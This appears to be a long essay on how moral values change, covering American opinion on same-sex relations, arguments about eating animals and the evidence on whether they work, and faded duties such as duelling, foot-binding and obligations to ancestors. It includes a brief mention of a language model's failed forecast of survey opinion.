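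Americans' support for same-sex marriage and moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations have recently declined. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65 per cent in May 2026. The share of Americans who consider gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, and is now 62 per cent. Republicans account for most of the decline. Their support for same-sex marriage has fallen from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent, while support among Democrats is unchanged at 87 per cent.

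### How much of the change was generational?

Average opinion can shift because people change their minds or because of cohort replacement. A cohort here is everyone born in the same year. Sociologists often separate the two with a method that Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989, which uses this equation:

change = b1 × years elapsed + b2 × shift in mean birth year

The first number, b1, is how much opinion changes each year among people born at the same time. The second, b2, is the difference in opinion, within a single survey, between people born one year apart.

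Suppose acceptance rises from 20 to 46 per cent between surveys in 1990 and 2010. Among people with the same birth year, acceptance rises by 1 point a year, so b1 is 1. In either survey, people born ten years later are 4 points more accepting, so b2 is 0.4. The average adult was born in 1945 in the first survey and 1960 in the second, a shift of 15 years rather than 20 because the population aged. Change within cohorts contributes 1 × 20 = 20 points and replacement contributes 0.4 × 15 = 6, which add up to the 26-point rise. Most of the rise would therefore have happened even if nobody had died or come of age.

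*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied the method to almost 40,000 answers to the question about same-sex relations.

| Period | Change within cohorts (points) | Cohort replacement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

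The paper's text gives the total rise as 37 points, but this appears to be a mistake, since its percentages imply 47. The two parts do not add up exactly to the total because the method fits straight lines to a trend that was not straight. In the first period, younger cohorts were already more accepting, but people of every age were becoming less so, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. After 1991 both effects increased acceptance, and change within cohorts soon became the larger of the two.

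This is unusual. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives a more typical example. In 1972, 42 per cent of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries. By 2019 about a quarter did, but opinion within each cohort had hardly changed. Views on premarital sex also changed mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones.

The calculation cannot show why people changed, or fully separate the effect of growing older from that of living through a particular period. Each round of the survey has different respondents, so change within a cohort is only indirect evidence that individuals changed their minds. But a cohort cannot become 20 or 30 points more accepting in a few decades without many of its members changing their minds.

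### Acquaintance, stories and arguments

In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans why they had changed their minds about same-sex marriage. About a third mentioned knowing someone gay, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website. About a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. Fewer mentioned equal rights or freedom from government interference. People do not always know why they changed their minds, but knowing someone gay had certainly become more common. Only one American in four knew a gay or lesbian person in 1985, and most do now, according to NORC's *Acceptance for Gay and Lesbian People Grows in the U.S* (2024). Over the same period, the share who would be very upset to have a gay child fell from 64 to 14 per cent.

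Knowing gay people can make someone more accepting, but gay people are also more likely to come out to friends who seem sympathetic. An experiment can avoid this problem. The best-known one, *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016) by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, concerned transgender people rather than gay men and lesbians. Broockman and Kalla had recently helped to show that an earlier canvassing study about same-sex marriage was probably fabricated.

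In Miami, 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters on their doorsteps, to a randomly chosen half about transgender people and to the rest about recycling. In the first group, the canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether a transgender person might feel the same. These conversations took about ten minutes and raised voters' warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than Americans' warmth towards gay people had risen between 1998 and 2012. The effect was still present three months later. These voters also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after hearing arguments against the law.

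In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), the same two researchers reported three larger experiments, in which canvassers spoke to almost 7,000 voters about immigrants or transgender people. The effects were smaller but lasted for months. When canvassers only made arguments and didn't exchange personal stories with voters, the researchers detected no effect.

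Asking someone to imagine another person's experience might count as part of reflection, since it may show them something they had overlooked. But an equally good story about a frightened parent might have moved the same voters the other way, and voters don't come close to hearing all the arguments in a ten-minute conversation with one side.

Changes in factual belief explain only part of the rise in acceptance. Many Americans once thought people became gay because of how they were raised. Survey Center on American Life (2023) found that half now say people are born gay or lesbian, while 32 per cent still attribute it to upbringing or environment. About two thirds support same-sex marriage, so many must do so without believing that homosexuality is inborn.

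### A forecast that missed the reversal

Ghenis (2026), in the working paper *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, suggests that forecasts of moral opinion could help people choose what values to give an AI. Ghenis gave GPT-4o, a language model whose training data ended in October 2023, six General Social Survey readings of acceptance of same-sex relations, from 11 per cent in 1973 to 62 per cent in 2021, and asked it to predict the figure for 2024. The model predicted 69 per cent, with a 90 per cent chance that the figure would be between 66 and 72, but the survey figure was 54.7 per cent.

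The survey's counts confirm the figure of 62 per cent for 2021 and show 61 per cent in 2022. *Sexual morality*, which uses the data for 2024, also finds that opposition has risen since 2020. The General Social Survey's *What's New in 2024* warns that recent changes may partly reflect the switch during the pandemic from face-to-face interviews to online questionnaires. The switch makes comparing 2018 with 2021 risky, but it explains the fall after 2022 less well, because the survey used the same design in 2022 and 2024. Gallup's separate polls also show a fall.

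Generational replacement cannot explain the fall either. Ghenis reports that between 2021 and 2024 acceptance fell by ten points among people aged 18 to 29 and by eight among those 65 and over. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, argue that many people think gay Americans have gained enough influence. The share saying the country needs to do more for gay rights fell from 50 per cent in 2020 to 39 per cent in 2025. That belief may well explain why fewer people want new policies, but it gives them no obvious reason to start calling gay relationships immoral.

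Ghenis thinks the decline is a temporary interruption of a long trend, and the model forecasts 80 per cent acceptance in 2100. Among the richest quarter of Americans, 67 per cent accept same-sex relations, compared with 43 per cent of the poorest. Ghenis suggests that greater wealth could make everyone more accepting, though he admits that income may not be the cause of the difference. Three years of decline do not refute a three-decade trend, but they are a reminder that nobody knew what was sustaining it.

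### Other countries

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. They found that values concerning tolerance and self-expression had grown further apart, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Big Think reports that 27 of the 40 values studied diverged. Views on whether homosexuality can be justified diverged the most, according to the blog post *World Value Drift*.

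Countries' values can diverge even when they all change in the same direction, if some change faster. Wealth does not fully explain the differences. Income per person rose by about the same amount in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality grew faster in Canada.

The law has moved both ways too. India legalised gay sex in 2018, ending a ban that British rulers had imposed in 1860. Botswana, Singapore, Mauritius and Namibia have since done the same. But in 2023 Uganda, where gay sex already carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, added the death penalty for what it calls "aggravated homosexuality". Iraq passed a law in 2024 that punishes gay sex with 10 to 15 years in prison, and Burkina Faso made homosexuality a crime in 2025. The same year, an appeal court in Trinidad and Tobago restored a ban that a lower court had struck down.

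### Which values moved

Sex between men was a hanging offence in England in 1835, and by 2014 men could marry each other there. Attitudes have changed far less in much of the world. Judgements of sex with young adolescents have instead become harsher. Many societies once permitted it, and it is now one of the acts that people condemn most strongly.

Whether basic values also changed depends on why people had objected. Those who feared that homosexuality caused earthquakes, weakened armies or lowered birth rates could accept gay couples after learning more about the world, but those who valued chastity for itself, or thought that unnatural acts injured God, would have had to give up that value or stop expecting others to live by it. Secular societies have largely done both, and have given much more weight to consent.

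Still, a medieval Christian would recognise much of what gay couples asked for. They wanted to promise fidelity, share a home and often raise children, and they wanted their neighbours to call it marriage. He might find their wedding abhorrent because he loved marriage and saw theirs as an imitation of it. He would find little chastity in a modern city, but he would also find families, churches and hospitals.

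Argument played a clearer part in changing British law than in changing American opinion, where knowing gay people and the example of others seem to have mattered more. Bentham reasoned his way to supporting legalisation almost two centuries before Parliament enacted it, but he started from the belief that only pleasure and pain matter. Someone who started from Aquinas's belief about nature could have reflected as long and as carefully and concluded that the law should stay as it was.

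## How far arguments about animals have changed opinion and practice

Bentham's belief that only pleasure and pain matter also gave him a reason to care about animals, since they feel both. More than two thousand years earlier, Indian ascetics and Greek philosophers had condemned killing animals, and some of their followers gave up meat, but most of the world went on eating it. People now kill far more animals than they did in Bentham's time, and they raise most of them in worse conditions.

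### Ancient arguments

Mahavira, the teacher most closely associated with the Indian religion of Jainism, probably lived in the sixth or fifth century BC. Jains treat non-violence towards all living things as their first duty. The *Acaranga Sutra*, one of their oldest texts, justifies this on the grounds that all beings like pleasure, hate pain and want to live. Jain monks and nuns sweep the ground in front of them to avoid crushing insects. Buddhists also have a rule against killing, but early Buddhist monks could eat meat that people put in their bowls, unless they had seen, heard or suspected that someone had killed the animal for them.

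Both religions taught that killing harms the killer in later lives. People who stop believing in rebirth lose that reason for sparing animals, but not the reason in the *Acaranga Sutra*.

The emperor Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, tried to put some of this into law. In edicts carved on rocks and pillars, he announced that hundreds of thousands of animals had once been killed every day for his kitchens, that only two peacocks and sometimes a deer were killed now, and that even this would stop. He also protected parrots, bats, tortoises and other listed species, along with all four-footed animals that people neither used nor ate. Historians have little evidence besides his own word of how far his subjects obeyed. But vegetarianism did become common in India, where 39 per cent of adults called themselves vegetarian in a Pew survey published in 2021.

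The Greek essayist Plutarch, born in the first century AD, wrote in *On the Eating of Flesh* that people asked why Pythagoras refused meat when they should ask what possessed the first man to eat a corpse. He thought starving early humans had an excuse that his well-fed contemporaries lacked. He also complained about people who sewed up the eyes of cranes and fattened them in the dark.

Two centuries later the philosopher Porphyry wrote *On Abstinence from Killing Animals* for a friend who had gone back to eating meat. The Stoics held that justice applies only among rational beings. Porphyry replied that animals perceive, remember and communicate, so they are rational to some degree, and killing harmless ones is unjust. But he was advising philosophers to give up meat, and he excused soldiers, athletes and manual workers.

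### The end of bull-baiting

Bentham discussed animals in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He hoped people would one day see that the number of a creature's legs is no better a reason to torment it than skin colour is to torment a person. He argued that a lack of reason or speech could not justify it either, since a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby. For him, the question was "Can they suffer?" But in the same footnote he defended eating meat, because he thought animals do not dread the future and a butcher can give them a quicker death than they would have in nature.

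British law moved towards this position. Elizabeth I had entertained ambassadors with bear-baiting, and in 1800 Parliament rejected a bill against bull-baiting, in which dogs attacked a tethered bull. In 1822 Richard Martin, an Irish MP, won a law that fined anyone who wantonly and cruelly beat or ill-treated horses, cows, sheep and similar animals. In 1835 Parliament made it illegal to keep a place for baiting bulls and bears or fighting cocks.

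Some supporters of these laws acted less from pity for the animals than from worry about rowdy crowds and idle workers. In 1809 the clergyman Sydney Smith complained that moral reformers attacked the amusements of the poor and ignored those of the rich, and England did not ban hunting foxes with dogs until 2004.

### Singer's argument

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer turned Bentham's question into an argument against most meat.

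1. Any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Equal suffering counts equally, whoever feels it. Discounting an animal's pain because of its species is like discounting a person's pain because of race or sex.
3. The animals that people usually eat can suffer.
4. Modern farms make them suffer a great deal.
5. Most people in rich countries could eat well without buying from these farms, and would mainly lose a taste they enjoy.
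6. So they should stop buying from them.

Steps 3 to 5 are factual claims, while step 2 is a value. Singer does not take step 2 to mean that animals and people should have the same rights, since a pig has no interest in voting. He also accepts that killing someone who has plans for the future may be worse than killing an animal that has none.

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams rejected step 2. He imagined wise and kindly aliens who conclude, after weighing everyone's interests, that the world would be better without humans. Williams thought that if someone agreed to help the aliens, other people could fairly ask that person, "Which side are you on?" On this view, loyalty to one's own species needs no further justification.

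But racists also appeal to loyalty, and even legitimate loyalty has limits. A mother may rescue her own child first, but she may not torture a neighbour's child to make her dinner taste better. The philosopher James Rachels gave a version of the argument that doesn't rely on equality, so someone who values humans far more than chickens can accept it. He claimed only that meat production causes great suffering, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason to cause it.

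### The growth of factory farming

Factory farming did not exist in 1900. In 1923 Cecile Steele of Delaware ordered 50 chicks and received 500 by mistake. She raised them in a shed and sold them for meat at a profit, and her neighbours copied her. Vitamin supplements and antibiotics later let farmers keep tens of thousands of birds indoors.

The world produced about 70 million tonnes of meat, excluding fish, in 1961 and more than 350 million in the early 2020s, while its population grew from about three billion to eight billion. According to Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), factory farms now send more than 70 billion land animals to slaughter each year. People kill about 200 million chickens a day.

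Intensive farming spread without anyone having to win a moral argument for it. Farmers competed on price, and shoppers bought cheaper chicken without seeing the sheds. A British court can now imprison a man for setting dogs on a badger, while supermarkets sell chickens from breeds that grow so fast that many of the birds have trouble walking. Laws against cruelty, taken alone, suggest that concern for animals has grown enormously since 1800, but the period looks like a moral disaster when judged by the amount of suffering people cause.

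Some governments have begun to restrict the worst farming conditions. The European Union has banned bare battery cages since 2012. But in 2022 Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming by 63 to 37 per cent. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 2023, slightly fewer than in 1999.

### Teaching students about meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether Rachels's argument changes what people buy. Their trial involved 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Before the trial, Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected them to change only their opinions.

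About half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat. They read a ten-page article by Rachels and debated it for fifty minutes. Students in these groups could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms, and a third of them finished it. The other groups discussed charity. About a week later, 43 per cent of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those in the charity groups.

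The researchers then examined receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cut-off meant to exclude small snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second. The fall lasted at least several weeks. Of the 133 students with enough receipts to tell, only one appeared to have become vegetarian. A separate test with restaurant vouchers showed no effect, with 10 per cent of each group choosing a meal without meat.

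In the first trial, all the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, so students may have been following their example. The film might also have mattered more than the argument. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) reports a second trial designed to check both explanations. Most of the assistants ate meat, and only half of the groups saw the film. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with or without the film. The share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent, and barely changed among students outside the courses. It fell further among students who saw the film, but the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students taught, so that difference may be due to chance. The pandemic ended their plan to follow students for a year or more.

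Students' opinions were a poor guide to their purchases. After the second trial, students who called eating meat unethical still bought it in 20 per cent of their purchases, compared with 26 per cent for other students. The researchers also invited students to promise anonymously to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who promised ranged from 5 to 79 per cent between groups. In one group, a student stood up and announced a promise, which seemed to encourage others. Some of the effect may therefore come from classmates' example.

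It is unclear how long such changes last. Andrew Jalil and two colleagues gave economics students a talk on how meat affects climate and health, rather than on arguments about animals. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the students' meat purchases fell by about 4 percentage points, then returned almost to their original level within the academic year. But *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) cites a follow-up by Jalil's team that found a reduction of 5.6 points lasting three years.

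Hankins and colleagues also ran two small trials. In the first, with 39 people, 73 per cent of those who watched a video about meat and the environment used a free voucher for a meatless meal, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The second, with 102 students, added a video on the ethics of animal farming, which had no statistically significant effect by itself.

Larger collections of evidence are less encouraging. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations. If a hundred people were ranked from those who eat the least meat to those who eat the most, an effect of that size would move the person in the middle up about three places. Appeals to animal welfare had an average effect of only 0.03.

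Reviewers disagree about this analysis. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, finds major faults, including guesswork in the effect calculations. The anonymous reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1* (2025) thought the statistics were strong but criticised the search for studies. Unless the analysis is badly wrong, the Riverside results are better than campaigners can usually expect.

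### What ethicists eat

Professional ethicists have spent years with these arguments. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the other professors. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in the share who had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. An extract from the study in the blog post *Meat Philosophy* reports that 81 per cent of female philosophers born in 1960 or later condemned eating mammals, but 38 per cent had done so at their last evening meal.

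Ethicists' views seem to have some effect on their diets. The blog post *do ethicists eat less meat* (2009) reports that 25.5 per cent of the ethicists surveyed claimed never to eat mammals, compared with 13.7 per cent of the professors outside philosophy, a statistically significant difference. In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a similar survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists there reported both stricter views and better conduct on vegetarianism. Neither survey can show that studying ethics changed anyone, because people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists.

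### Brown's comparison with slavery

Brown compares the people who deplored the slave trade but did nothing about it to today's meat eaters, who he thinks already know that killing animals is cruel. He would not be surprised if later generations concluded, mistakenly in his view, that people today had failed to notice the cruelty. He adds that shoppers never see how meat is made, and that campaigners against the slave trade likewise had to make people look at something they already knew about.

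The comparison fits ethicists who condemn eating meat but still eat it. It fits other people less well, because most of them do not seem to hold the view that Brown says they are ignoring. Only 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy condemned eating mammals, and only 37 per cent of the students in the second Riverside trial condemned factory-farmed meat before their class. Another difference is that enslaved people could revolt and publish accounts of their lives, whereas chickens, as Forethought points out, cannot speak up for themselves.

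### Sympathy for animals or dislike of cruelty

Baiting animals for fun was once respectable and is now a crime in Britain and many other countries. Opinion about eating animals has barely moved outside a small minority, despite arguments against it that go back more than two thousand years. The primatologist Jane Goodall and Ingrid Newkirk, who co-founded the campaign group PETA, both say Singer's book made them vegetarians, but the production of cheap chicken has changed the treatment of animals far more than any philosopher has.

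The change in basic values may also be smaller than the ban on baiting suggests. Aquinas and Immanuel Kant condemned cruelty to animals mainly because they thought it made people cruel to one another. Someone who agrees with them will object to a crowd that enjoys a bear's pain, but need not object to a chicken shed, where nobody enjoys the suffering. A person who cares about the suffering itself should usually find the shed worse, because it holds thousands of animals. Present laws fit Aquinas and Kant's view better than they fit a concern for the suffering itself.

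Another explanation is that people keep practices that are hard to give up. Baiting was easy to give up once people had other amusements, but giving up meat would change people's daily meals. Ashoka's general protection covered only four-footed animals that nobody used or ate, and Quakers gave up slaves most readily where they depended on them least. Meat grown from animal cells could help to distinguish between the two explanations. If it became cheap, and people who switched to it then began to condemn slaughter, they had probably cared about animals all along but found it too hard to give up meat.

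### A world that counted animals equally

Suppose that everyone, after reflection, accepted Singer's claim that equal suffering counts equally. Farmers would close their factory farms, and scientists would give up many animal experiments. Some people would find parts of this abhorrent. A Muslim family might lose the sacrifice at Eid, and a parent might watch a child die of a disease that animal research could have cured. But people would still have families, friendships, music and most of their religious life, so this world would be demanding but not alien.

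The Jains provide some historical evidence that people whose concern for animals often seems extreme to outsiders can still lead lives in which most outsiders would see some value. They have held this concern for centuries while marrying, trading, building temples and running shelters for sick animals. They do not count all animals equally, however, since Jain teaching ranks living things by how many senses they have.

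Wild animals could change this answer. Most of them die young, from hunger, disease or predators, and a government that gave their suffering full weight might try to redesign or remove forests. Insects are a harder problem. By a common estimate, more than a billion are alive for every person. If each could suffer even slightly, and if many small pains add up to a large one, their interests might outweigh everything humans care about. A society that acted on this might devote nearly all its resources to insects and keep very few people, and most people today would see little of value in such a society. Whether reflection leads there depends partly on whether insects feel anything, which nobody yet knows. It also depends on whether it is right to add up pains in this way, which discoveries about insects could not settle.

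## Honour and ancestors as duties that have faded

The usual examples of moral change are slavery, the burning of heretics and public dismemberment, which writers choose partly because almost everyone is glad that Western societies gave them up. Anyone who searches history for practices that now seem wrong will end up with a list of errors that people later corrected, whatever else changed. People in almost any century could use this method to conclude that their own morals were the best so far, because they would choose the examples by their own standards.

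This selection problem affects what past change suggests about reflected values. If moral change mostly corrects errors, the people who made those errors might have agreed with the changes once they saw their mistakes. A fairer sample would include duties that mattered greatly to people in the past and hardly matter now. Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that histories of moral progress leave such cases out. Historians call it progress when a society starts to care about a new group, but when it stops caring about something, they say there was never anything there to care about.

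### Wellington's duel

On 21 March 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, rode to Battersea Fields in London to fight a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea. The earl opposed Wellington's bill to let Catholics sit in Parliament. He had accused Wellington in a newspaper of feigning zeal for the Protestant religion while plotting against it, and refused to retract the charge. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah opens *The Honor Code* (2010), his book on how moral revolutions happen, with this duel. *Honor Code Excerpt* describes how Wellington fired and missed, and the earl then raised his pistol over his head and fired into the air.

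The Earl of Winchilsea's second, the friend who negotiated for him, had a written apology in his pocket. According to the Portuguese edition of Appiah's book, *O código de honra* (2012), the second explained that the earl felt free to apologise now that he had faced the duke's shot; an earlier apology might have looked like fear.

Wellington had good reasons not to duel the earl. He was not keen on duelling and never fought again. English law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, and the Church condemned it. If he had died, the country would have lost its prime minister during a constitutional crisis, and if he had killed the earl, he would at least have had to resign.

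In an interview with Big Think, Appiah defines honour as an entitlement to respect under some code. Wellington's code applied only among gentlemen, whom it treated as equals. If one gentleman insulted another, the insulted man could demand a duel, and a gentleman who refused could lose the respect of the rest.

### Why gentlemen stopped duelling

People knew the objections to duelling for centuries before it ended. Critics pointed out that the better shot could win even if he was in the wrong. Andrew's *Scandal, the Law and the Press* describes how British clergymen, moralists and newspapers condemned duelling from 1760 to 1830. They called for tougher laws, but Parliament passed none, and the courts seldom used the punishments they already had.

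Appiah thinks duelling ended because it stopped conferring honour, and he doubts that people were "bowled over by new moral arguments" (quoted in Anisfield-Wolf Book Awards, *Kwame Anthony Appiah Speaks on National Honor at Severance Hall Lecture*, 2013). Fighting a duel had shown that a man was a gentleman, but it no longer did once merchants, lawyers and doctors began to duel too in the early nineteenth century. A growing popular press also made duelling look ridiculous. England's last fatal duel took place in 1852.

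A review of Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books accepts that changes in social class mattered, but suggests that they gave the old moral arguments new force. That seems right. A loss of prestige can explain why people gave up duelling, but they also came to condemn it, and for that they needed the arguments. Gentlemen gave up powdered wigs too, but nobody decided that wearing them was wrong. London duels had also become much less deadly during the eighteenth century, as people grew less tolerant of violence and gentlemen turned to newspapers and the courts to defend their names.

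Demetriou (2013), reviewing *The Honor Code*, adds that religious feeling, like honour, has delayed many reforms. Someone could write a similar book claiming that moral revolutions have to wait for religion.

It is less clear whether a basic value changed. Appiah thinks people still want to deserve respect and only the code for earning it has changed. The sociologist Peter Berger argued in 1970 that modern societies had replaced honour with dignity, which everyone has equally and nobody has to fight to keep. If Berger is right, Wellington's successors no longer hold a value he was ready to die for. Few people today would think less of a politician who responded to slander by suing or by saying nothing.

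### The end of foot-binding

Foot-binding in China lasted about a thousand years and then mostly disappeared within a generation. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot and wrapped it tightly until it was pointed and about four inches long. This caused years of pain and, by one estimate, killed a tenth of girls. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to ban the practice in 1665 and again in 1847.

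In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explains why foot-binding lasted so long and ended so suddenly. He treats it as a convention that each family followed because it expected other families to. Parents believed that a girl with natural feet would not find a good husband, so even a couple who hated the custom had to follow it or risk their daughter's future.

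Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a district has about 100 families, and *x* is the number of *other* families that have stopped binding and will accept brides with natural feet. A family's prospects, in arbitrary points, might be:

binding = x ÷ 2

natural feet = x − 20

When everyone binds, *x* is 0, and a family that stops alone drops from 0 points to −20. If everyone stopped, each family would have about 80. A group of slightly more than 20 families could stop together, marry their children to one another and be better off than when everyone bound. But binding also gains value as others stop, because bound feet then stand out more, so until about 40 families have stopped, any of them could do better still by going back to binding. Beyond 40, natural feet are the better choice for every family, and the remaining families stop too.

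Reformers found a way for families to give up footbinding together. In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their Chinese converts, whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Breaking a public pledge would damage a family's honour, which gave members a reason to keep it. Larger societies followed in 1895 and 1897, and one eventually had 300,000 members. The societies also taught people about the harm of binding. If such teaching took 6 points from binding in the example and added 6 to natural feet, the tipping point would fall from 40 families to 16, and a group of slightly more than 20 would already be past it.

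Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, footbinding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe successive groups of girls, since older women could not undo the damage to their feet.

The anthropologist Hill Gates doubts that the anti-footbinding societies had much influence outside the cities, because the people she surveyed almost never remembered hearing their message. She argues that factory goods replaced the cloth that girls with bound feet had made at home. Mackie replies that country people may have copied the elite without hearing the campaign's message directly.

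Appiah gives more weight to national shame. Kang Youwei, an official who advised the emperor, wrote in 1898 that nothing made the Chinese "objects of ridicule so much as footbinding". Appiah writes in The Philosophers' Magazine (*In Defence of Honour*) that this puzzled him at first, since he ranks national honour very low among the reasons not to hurt small girls.

On Mackie's account, we can learn little from foot-binding about whether values can become alien. According to a Ming dynasty saying, parents who cared about a son should be strict about his studies, and those who cared about a daughter should be strict about her foot-binding. Mackie thinks female genital cutting in Africa is a similar convention, and told UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10* that parents "do it because they love their daughters" and will stop for the same reason. Chinese parents wanted good marriages for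 their daughters both before and after 1900, yet they came to reject a thousand-year-old practice in about twenty years. Even a fast and complete reversal therefore need not involve much change in basic values.

### Duties to the dead

Duties to ancestors faded more slowly, and more may have been lost with them. Gwern quotes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama on early Greek and Roman families, who believed that a dead man accepted offerings only from his own descendants, so a man without a son would have nobody to look after his soul. Families valued land partly because their dead were buried in it, and they held it in trust for the dead and the unborn, so no individual could simply sell it.

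The anthropologist Hugh Baker compares Chinese kinship to a rope that stretches to infinity in both directions and passes over a razor, which is the present. If the man now alive dies without an heir, the rope is cut, and all his ancestors and unborn descendants die with him.

Gwern contrasts this with people today, who often cannot name their great-grandparents and sell the family estate when they think the market has peaked. Courts limit how long a dead person's wishes can control property. People have burned Egyptian mummies as fuel and ground them into brown paint. Gwern concludes that the moral circle has shrunk to exclude the dead, as it has excluded gods, whose worship most Western societies no longer treat as a public duty.

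He exaggerates how far duties to the dead have faded. Most people still expect courts to carry out a will, and are outraged when vandals smash gravestones. Since 1990, American law has required museums that receive federal money to return Native American remains to their descendants and tribes. Still, very few people in rich Western countries now organise their marriages, property and number of children around what they owe the dead.

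Gwern also discusses an objection from the writer C. S. Lewis, who said that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, and that this was no moral advance. Perhaps people likewise stopped feeding the dead because they stopped believing the dead get hungry. Something like this happened in England in 1547, when the government seized money people had left for masses for their souls. Protestants denied that purgatory existed, so they thought the masses helped nobody. But if changes in factual belief don't count as narrowing the moral circle, they shouldn't count as widening it either, and the case against slavery also relied partly on correcting factual beliefs.

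Some people kept up their duties to the dead after they stopped believing that the dead were aware of them. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi, writing in the third century BC, noted that rain comes after prayers for rain just as it comes without them. He wrote that common people think sacrifices to the dead have to do with ghosts, while gentlemen regard them as part of the human way. He still thought the rites essential because they expressed grief, longing and respect, so learning that the dead feel nothing would have given him little reason to abandon them.

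### Improvement and degeneration together

Stuart Armstrong, who has researched how an AI could learn human values, argues that the present is both better and worse by past standards. Many changes benefited people who had been treated badly. He thinks almost everyone in history would agree that a slave should be freed if this would benefit the slave and not harm society. On his account, most defences of slavery therefore relied on claims that slaves were better off enslaved or that others benefited enough to justify it.

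Armstrong sees no trend towards improvement in how honour and family life have changed. People in the past might be horrified that their descendants gossip about celebrities and rarely see their second cousins. They might admit that modern courts are fairer than private revenge and still ask why free men had become so "supine". Cultures also differ in how they balance opposed virtues, such as pride and humility or honesty and tact, and Armstrong sees no reason to think these balances are improving. He expects future people to go on treating one another better while moving away from present values in matters like these. He calls this movement "degeneration", meaning only that values move away from those of whoever is judging.

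One reader objected that defenders of slavery also valued something for its own sake. In 1860 John Townsend of South Carolina wrote that white skin was a title of nobility in the South, and that even the poorest white man could take pride in it. Abolition threatened that rank, so it was not a pure gain by Townsend's standards. Armstrong answered that a man who values close families can want them for everyone, and said he could see no equivalent for slavery. The two values do differ in this way, because not everyone can hold a superior rank. That difference gives people today a reason to regret the loss of close families more than the loss of white supremacy, but it doesn't show that Townsend cared any less about what he stood to lose.

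### Old purposes and new institutions

The decline of honour and family duty may also reflect a change in people's methods rather than in what they ultimately want. Where there are no police, a man known for avenging insults is less likely to be robbed. Large families fed the old and nursed the sick. Courts, pensions and hospitals now provide much of this protection and care, and strong loyalty to relatives can harm other people through nepotism.

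Armstrong accepts that honour had such uses but denies that they are all people cared about. Likewise, sex spreads genes, but people want it for its own sake, even when they use contraception. Appiah similarly says that a person with a real sense of honour feels shame about a disgraceful act that nobody else has noticed, although this shame does nothing to protect his reputation.

One test of whether people value a duty for its own sake is whether they would give it up if something else achieved its purpose. Wellington could have sued Winchilsea for libel but chose to risk his life in a duel. This is not conclusive, because a court could not have restored his standing among gentlemen. Xunzi is a clearer case, since he defended the rites even though he did not believe they did anything for the dead.

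### What they would miss

Wellington might not have missed duelling, since in old age he was a prominent member of an association against it. Someone more devoted to honour might despise modern people as timid, but would still find soldiers and athletes who would be ashamed to win by cheating.

Baker says that in traditional Chinese thinking a man's existence as an individual was insignificant compared with his existence as the representative of his whole line. In a modern city, a man who thought this way would meet people who had decided not to have children and did not know where their great-grandparents were buried. Even if he learned every relevant fact about death, he could still think that these people, however healthy and kind, had lost the main point of being alive. If he cared only about continuing the line, a city of childless people would be nearly worthless to him. But few people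 can have been so single-minded, and parents who worried about a son's studies and a daughter's marriage clearly cared about their living children too.

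## How much of the change came from argument and reflection

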